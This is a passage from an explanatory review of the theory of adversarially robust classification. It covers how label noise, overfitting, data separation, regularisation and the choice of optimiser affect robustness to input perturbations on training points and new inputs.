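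This suggests that capacity was not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. The comparison is not controlled, though, because the result may cover only the 10,000 test images, and fitting 50,000 images robustly is harder. The cause for the remaining 6% of attacked training images is therefore still unknown.

In this case the only problem is that training achieves too small a radius. The data and the definition are unaffected, and a maximal radius exists if the architecture can fit the training set.

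### Stopping short of a perfect fit

Practitioners often deliberately accept training errors to improve accuracy on new inputs. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen units during training. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES with its strongest penalty, accuracy fell on attacked training images but rose on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.8%, while test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. On SVHN, training accuracy fell from 82.0% to 69.2%, while test accuracy rose from 58.1% to 63.2%.

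Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Rice and co-authors that tried several remedies for overfitting in adversarial training and found that only early stopping helped to some extent. The classifier it returns may misclassify training points, although stopping early does not change which classifiers exist. We can infer little about that classifier from theorems about the limit of training. Even when every label is correct, the radius may be far from its maximum, as it was after the first step in the linear example with nine + points and one − point.

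Data augmentation changes the training set. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues randomly shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction and randomly mirrored it. This produces 162 versions of each image, or 8.1 million training inputs. Fitting all of them perfectly is a stricter condition than fitting the 50,000 originals, and the half-distance can only stay the same or shrink. Stronger augmentation can give the same input two different labels. For example, a photograph of a bird and one of an aeroplane could become identical if both are cropped to show only sky.

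When data have few features and many records, some identical inputs may unavoidably have different labels. A table with ten yes/no columns has at most 1,024 different rows, so 10,000 records repeat each row about ten times on average. If each record has a 10% chance of carrying the less common label for its row, ten records with the same row all have the same label only about 35% of the time, so most rows appear with both labels. No classifier can fit such a table perfectly, however many parameters it has. The table does not meet the definition of separability, so the linear theorems do not apply.

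Precise numerical columns make exact repeats rare but still leave some records very close together. For n random points in a d-dimensional unit cube, the smallest distance between any two is roughly n^(−2/d), because there are about n² pairs and each pair is within distance s with probability about s^d. For 10,000 records, this distance is 0.00000001 with one column, 0.01 with four and 0.4 with twenty. If the labels are noisy, some of the closest pairs have different labels, so h is similar in size. A large enough network can fit such a table and the definition applies, but with very few columns the largest possible radius is practically zero.

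Images do not resemble random points in a cube, but their many dimensions help explain why h is comparatively large for them. Little is known about other kinds of data. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how properties of the data affect robustness and found that most ran experiments only on images. It also found no standard measure of the separation between classes in concrete data sets.

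### Next-token prediction

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. The same context can have several valid continuations. If a context occurs four times in the training text, followed three times by "mat" and once by "sofa", the labels contradict one another, as in the SVHN pair. The average loss on these four examples is lowest when the model gives "mat" a probability of ¾ and "sofa" a probability of ¼. That minimum is about 0.56, the entropy of the observed continuations.

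No classifier labels all four examples correctly, so neither the definition of a maximally robust classifier nor ordinary separability applies. In 2024 Christos Thrampoulidis proposed replacement conditions for a linear model in which each context c has a fixed vector h_c. The model has a weight vector w_z for each token z and gives the token a probability proportional to exp(w_z·h_c). Let p_c(z) be the share of occurrences of c that z follows. There are two conditions:

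- *Compatibility:* some weights satisfy (w_z − w_z′)·h_c = ln(p_c(z)/p_c(z′)) whenever z and z′ both follow c in the training text.
- *Separability:* some weights satisfy (w_z − w_z′)·h_c = 0 for all such pairs, and (w_z − w_v)·h_c ≥ 1 whenever z follows c and v never does.

If both conditions hold, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the entropy. Adding R times the weights from the separability condition to those from the compatibility condition keeps the probabilities of the observed tokens in the correct ratios, while the probability of every unobserved token tends to zero as R grows. If each context has only one continuation, the compatibility condition holds trivially and the separability condition reduces to multiclass linear separability.

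Both conditions hold if the context vectors are linearly independent, because we can then choose the scores for each context freely. This requires at least as many dimensions as distinct contexts. With fewer dimensions, compatibility can fail. Suppose two contexts have the one-dimensional vectors 1 and 2, and A or B follows each. If A and B are equally frequent after the first context, the model can match this only if w_A − w_B is zero. It then has to give A and B equal probabilities after the second context too, even if A is three times as frequent there.

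Thrampoulidis shows that, when the conditions hold, the weights learned by gradient descent have two components. One converges to finite weights that reproduce the observed ratios, and the other grows without bound in the direction with the largest margin between observed and unobserved tokens. This result is a counterpart to the linear theorem, but it does not guarantee that the model's most likely token is robust.

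Longer training eventually maximises the perturbation a linear model can tolerate on linearly separable data, but it can drive that tolerance towards zero when the data are not separable. Suppose the context (1, 0) is followed by A three times and by B once, and the context (0, 1) is followed by A once. The model's predictions depend only on u = w_A − w_B, the difference between the weight vectors for A and B. Gradient descent brings u₁ to ln 3, or about 1.1, while u₂ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. After the first context, the model ranks A above B, and no perturbation of the context vector with an ℓ2 length below u₁/‖u‖₂ can change that. With zero initial weights and a step size of 0.5, this radius is about 0.20 after 1,000 steps and 0.09 after a million.

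The entropy floor comes only from contexts that recur with different next tokens. A passage of several hundred words usually occurs once in the training text, so no other example conflicts with its next token. A large enough network could in principle fit all such examples exactly. But pretraining typically goes through most of its text only a few times, and the loss on long contexts usually stays above zero because training ends before the network has memorised the text.

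## What a perfect robust fit says about unseen inputs

As Faghri and colleagues acknowledge, a robust radius guarantees correct labels only near the training points, but people use classifiers on new inputs. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis version of their paper, describes its results as "independent of the data distribution", so they hold for any separable training set. But because the results assume nothing about where new inputs come from, we can't use them to work out how many of those inputs the classifier will label correctly.

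### From training points to new examples

Robustness on new inputs is usually measured by the adversarial error at radius ε, the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label to some input within ε of a new example. A robust fit with radius r withstands perturbations of size ε at any new example less than r − ε from a training point of its own class. Its adversarial error is therefore at most the probability that a new example is at least r − ε from every training point of its own class.

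Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculate how many training points are enough for low adversarial error when the inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and some classifier is right about every possible example at ℓ∞ radius r. With 37⌈1/r⌉^d training points, the nearest-point rule has an average adversarial error of at most 1% at radius r/2. The number comes from dividing the cube into K = ⌈1/r⌉^d cells with sides of at most r. If a cell has probability p, a new example falls into it while all n training points miss it with probability p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(en). Summing over the cells gives at most K/(en), which is just under 1% for n = 37K.

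For r = 0.1 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, this requires more than 10^3073 examples. But only cells that an example can fall into count, so data that occupy only a million cells would require 37 million examples.

Prach and Lampert also prove that some problems need exponentially many examples. For a training set of 50,000, their construction has 23 dimensions. The first 22 coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary fixed function of them. The last coordinate is a small multiple of the label, say 0.01 or −0.01. A linear classifier that uses only the last coordinate classifies every unperturbed input correctly, but a perturbation of 0.01 can erase the label information in that coordinate. A classifier that computes the arbitrary function from the first 22 coordinates can ignore the last one and withstand any perturbation smaller than 1.

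No training algorithm can learn that function from 50,000 examples, because they cover at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million combinations of the first 22 coordinates. For the other combinations, the label could as easily be + as −. Averaged over all such functions, any algorithm's accuracy is at most 50.6% once an attack sets the last coordinate to zero. The training set is still easy to fit robustly. Its points with different labels are more than 2 apart, so the nearest-point rule classifies every training point correctly under any perturbation of size up to 1. On new inputs, a perturbation one-hundredth that size reduces the same rule to guessing.

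CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 together contain about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these directions reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variance. Given only these, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 fitted 97% of the training images with a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but an ordinary network reached only 43% test accuracy. The directions in which images vary most therefore tend to be good for fitting robustly but poor for generalising.

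They also trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping computation fixed. Each doubling of the training set raised the share of test images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.14 by about 5 percentage points.

### Distributions that allow a robust classifier

More data can help only if the distribution allows a robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if the examples of at least one class are concentrated, meaning they fall mostly in a very small part of the input space. Suppose the inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and some classifier has an adversarial error of at most q at ℓ2 radius ε. Then, for at least one class, an example falls with probability at least 1 − q in a set whose volume is at most e^(−dε) times that of the region where the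 classifier predicts that class.

A robustly classified input has to be at least ε inside the region for its class, but in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. Images with 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 fit into a ball of radius 55.4. A perturbation of 0.5 is about 0.009 of that radius, so only about 10⁻¹² of the ball's volume is at least 0.5 from its boundary.

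Concentration is not sufficient, because both classes could concentrate on the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on overlap. Each class must have its own set that contains all but a fraction q of its examples, and at most a fraction g of its examples may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has an adversarial error of at most q + g. This classifier predicts each class throughout the ε-neighbourhood of that class's set, except where the neighbourhoods of different classes overlap.

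In one example, the inputs lie in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. One class fills a very thin slab around x₁ = 0 and the other a very thin slab around x₂ = 0. At ε = 0.05, some classifier has an adversarial error of only slightly more than 10%. But the slabs cross, so as the training set grows, the smallest distance between differently labelled points tends to zero, and so does the largest possible robust radius on the training set. This radius can therefore be tiny even when some classifier is robust on most new inputs. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists and gives no general method for finding it.

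### How a wrong label affects its neighbours

In a noisy training set, some inputs have the wrong label. Unlike a contradictory duplicate, a mislabelled input doesn't prevent a perfect fit, but the fit then includes the error. An adversary can exploit this by moving a nearby, correctly classified input onto the mislabelled one.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose that N balls of radius s together contain a fraction c of all examples, each ball has a probability of at least b/N, and all inputs in a ball have the same true label. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

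(N/(ηb)) · ln(N/t),

then with probability at least 1 − t, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c at radius 2s. With that many examples, every ball is likely to contain a mislabelled training point, and any two inputs in a ball are at most 2s apart.

For example, suppose 100 separate balls each contain 1% of the examples, and 1% of the labels are wrong. With 50,000 training examples, a given ball has only a 0.7% chance of containing no mislabelled point. The average adversarial error at radius 2s is then at least 99.3%, even though a classifier that errs only at the mislabelled points would be right about almost every unperturbed input.

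When some training labels are wrong, a larger robust radius can increase error on new inputs, because the classifier gives the wrong labels to more of the surrounding inputs. Suppose every input between 0 and 1 truly belongs to the + class, and the training points are 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, with 0.5 wrongly labelled −. The maximally robust classifier predicts − between 0.45 and 0.55. If new inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it misclassifies 10% of them without an attack and 50% under an attack of radius 0.2. A classifier that predicts − only in a tiny interval around 0.5 has a much smaller robust radius, but it misclassifies almost no inputs without an attack and about 40% under the same attack.

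Sanyal and colleagues also construct a problem in which one class of classifiers is more robust because it can't separate the data. The inputs lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and each interval has one true label. Classifiers in the first class must give each interval a single label, so they can't fit both a correct and an incorrect label in the same interval. With enough examples, the one that fits best gives each interval its most common label and has no adversarial error at radii below ¼. A second class can fit every label, and some of its perfect fits have no error on unperturbed inputs. But with enough noisy examples, every perfect fit has an adversarial error of at least 10%, however small the radius.

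In experiments, networks trained to zero error became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as the share of wrong labels increased. Some of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong turned out to be mislabelled. These networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which may explain part of their lower accuracy on unperturbed test images.

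Label noise only partly explains why networks are fragile, since Sanyal and colleagues found them much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends their theorem to all input distributions on a bounded region. In its experiments, however, human labellers' mistakes did less harm than uniformly random wrong labels.

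### Benign overfitting under attack

Researchers use the term benign overfitting when fitting noise does no harm on unperturbed inputs, as can happen. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study it in linear regression, where the output is a number, using the shortest weight vector that fits every training output. Under their conditions, this vector's excess error on new inputs tends to zero as the training set grows, but its error under ℓ2 perturbations of any fixed size tends to infinity.

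Suppose each input has one strong coordinate with variance 1, which determines the output with slope 1, and 100,000 weak coordinates with variance 0.00001 each, which have no effect on the output. The 1,000 training outputs contain noise with variance 0.1. The exact fit with the shortest weight vector uses the weak coordinates to reproduce the noise. The weak parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal and have a length of about 1, so the weights on the weak coordinates have a squared length of about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.

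On a new input, these weights add an error with variance 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001, which is negligible. But the weight vector has length about 10, so an adversary who perturbs the input by 0.1 along that vector shifts the prediction by about 1, while the true output can shift by at most 0.1.

In general, the squared length of the weights that fit the noise is about nv/T, where v is the noise variance and T is the total variance of the weak coordinates. The theorem requires this ratio to grow without bound. Hao and Zhang also show that, under further conditions, ridge regression, which penalizes the squared weights, can't make the ordinary and the adversarial error small at the same time. So even when a model has enough parameters for a smooth fit, as the law of robustness requires, training may not find one.

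Overfitting can also be benign under adversarial attack. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) consider two clusters with centres μ and −μ and a small fraction η of wrong labels. They prove that adversarial training fits the noisy training set, yet the adversarial test error still approaches η as the dimension d grows. Since the test labels are noisy too, this is close to the best possible error.

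The wrong labels do so little damage because the inputs are far apart. The theorem requires d to exceed a multiple of n² ln n, and with variance 1 per coordinate, two inputs are about √(2d) apart. The radius of an ℓ2 attack is at most a constant, so an adversary can't move a correct input onto a mislabelled one, and the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues doesn't apply. In these clusters T is of order d, so nv/T also shrinks, which violates Hao and Zhang's condition.

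In simulations with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, Chen and colleagues got zero training error in every setting. When the length of μ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, the adversarial error fell steadily towards 10%. When it grew only as d^0.2, the error first fell and then rose, as their theory suggests. Image classifiers are far from meeting the requirement on d, since n² is 2.5 billion for 50,000 images.

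### Clean labels

If the regression data contain no noise, the shortest exact fit is a projection of the true weight vector, so it can't be longer than that vector. Hao and Zhang conclude that the fit is always robust. But the projection can point in a different direction from the true vector, and Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that this can hurt robustness when the adversary may use only perturbations that leave the true output unchanged.

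With independent normal inputs and twice as many dimensions as examples, the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly is half the true weight vector plus an equally long component at right angles to it, which an adversary can exploit. For a true vector of length 1 and ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.4, the calculated mean squared error under attack is 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best ridge penalty.

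The best ridge solution improves slightly on the exact fit. With eight times as many dimensions as examples, it reduces the error from 1.09 to 0.999, but this has little practical value because predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1.

The classification results are more informative. The label was the sign of the first coordinate, and training used ℓ∞ perturbations. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 dimensions and a radius of 0.1, adversarial training without a penalty reached 100% accuracy on the perturbed training set, but stopping earlier or keeping a ridge penalty gave lower error on new inputs, both with and without an attack.

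The true rule is not the maximally robust classifier on this training set. Among 1,000 values from a standard normal distribution, the one closest to zero is typically about 0.001 away from it, so the true rule's robust radius is about 0.001. Another linear classifier labels every training point correctly under perturbations of up to 0.1, but only by putting weight on many irrelevant coordinates. Those weights add to the ℓ1 norm, which determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can shift the score. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that ridge regularisation helps because it favours a large average margin, which the true rule has, over a large minimum margin.

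They also found that, without a ridge penalty, training produced more robust models when enough labels were flipped that the data was no longer robustly separable. They don't recommend this, because the best ridge penalty improved robustness more. But it shows that using data that isn't robustly separable can help when it stops training from reaching a harmful solution.

The different outcomes in classification come from different assumptions.

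| | Donhauser and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | a fixed multiple of n | more than a multiple of n² ln n |
| Inputs | one cloud, with many points near the true boundary | two clusters, with centres that move apart as d grows |
| Training labels | all correct | a small fraction wrong |
| Attack | ℓ∞, with a radius that shrinks as 1/√d | ℓp with finite p, with a radius below the margin and at most a constant |
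| Perfect robust fit | less robust than a regularised solution | adversarial error close to the noise rate |

Clean labels are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust fit to generalise. The inputs' position relative to the true boundary and the number of dimensions per example can matter more.

### Robust overfitting in deep networks

Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a deep network's error on adversarial test images can rise if adversarial training continues for too long, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 128/255, stopping early reduced the error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Donhauser and colleagues found that early stopping also helped shallow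 networks on MNIST images of 1s and 3s from which they had removed questionable examples, so wrong labels are probably not the only cause.

Later work shows that failure to fit the training data is not the main obstacle to robustness. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network with Lipschitz constant 1 for 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10. It fitted almost every training image with a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of 1, about 70% of the half-distance of 1.4, but did much worse on test images at every radius. Depending on the loss function, a single architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary test accuracy or 61.7% accuracy with a guaranteed radius of 0.14, but not both. In the 2025 version of their paper, they still describe robust classification as "far from solved".

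*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and also generalise robustly if the perturbation radius is small, the data are of high quality and the classes are well separated. This separation must hold for all possible inputs, whereas the half-distance h depends only on the training points. If the true function is smooth enough, a number of parameters proportional to n is sufficient. But the proof constructs these networks using knowledge of the distribution, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

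Shi and colleagues support the separation assumption with a half-distance of 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues measured 0.212 as the full distance, so the half-distance is 0.106, which still exceeds the usual attack radius.

### Equal training robustness, different test robustness

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, study how the choice of optimiser affects robustness on new inputs. They assume that a linear rule w* labels every possible example correctly within the attack radius. For ℓ∞ attacks and m training examples, they then bound the adversarial error of maximum-margin classifiers. The terms that depend on the attack are

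ε‖w*‖₁/(2√m) for the ℓ1 norm and ε√d‖w*‖₂/(2√m) for the ℓ2 norm.

If w* has four nonzero weights of equal size and d = 512, the second term is about 11 times the first. This favours coordinate descent, the optimiser paired with ℓ∞ robustness. But if w* uses all the coordinates and each input has only a few nonzero entries, the rest of the bound favours gradient descent. The optimiser that gives the largest ℓ∞ radius on the training set therefore need not give the lowest adversarial error on new inputs.

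These bounds are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting accuracy. When both w* and the inputs are dense, the bounds fall below 100% only when the number of examples is of order d² or more, which is over 60,000 for d = 512. The simulations used at most 1,024 examples. In this dense setting, the methods generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent.

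Tsilivis and colleagues observed a similar effect in one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on 250 MNIST images to distinguish 2s from 7s. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, gradient descent and sign gradient descent both reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images. On attacked test images, sign gradient descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on average, and it also avoided robust overfitting. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, however, gradient descent generalised better.
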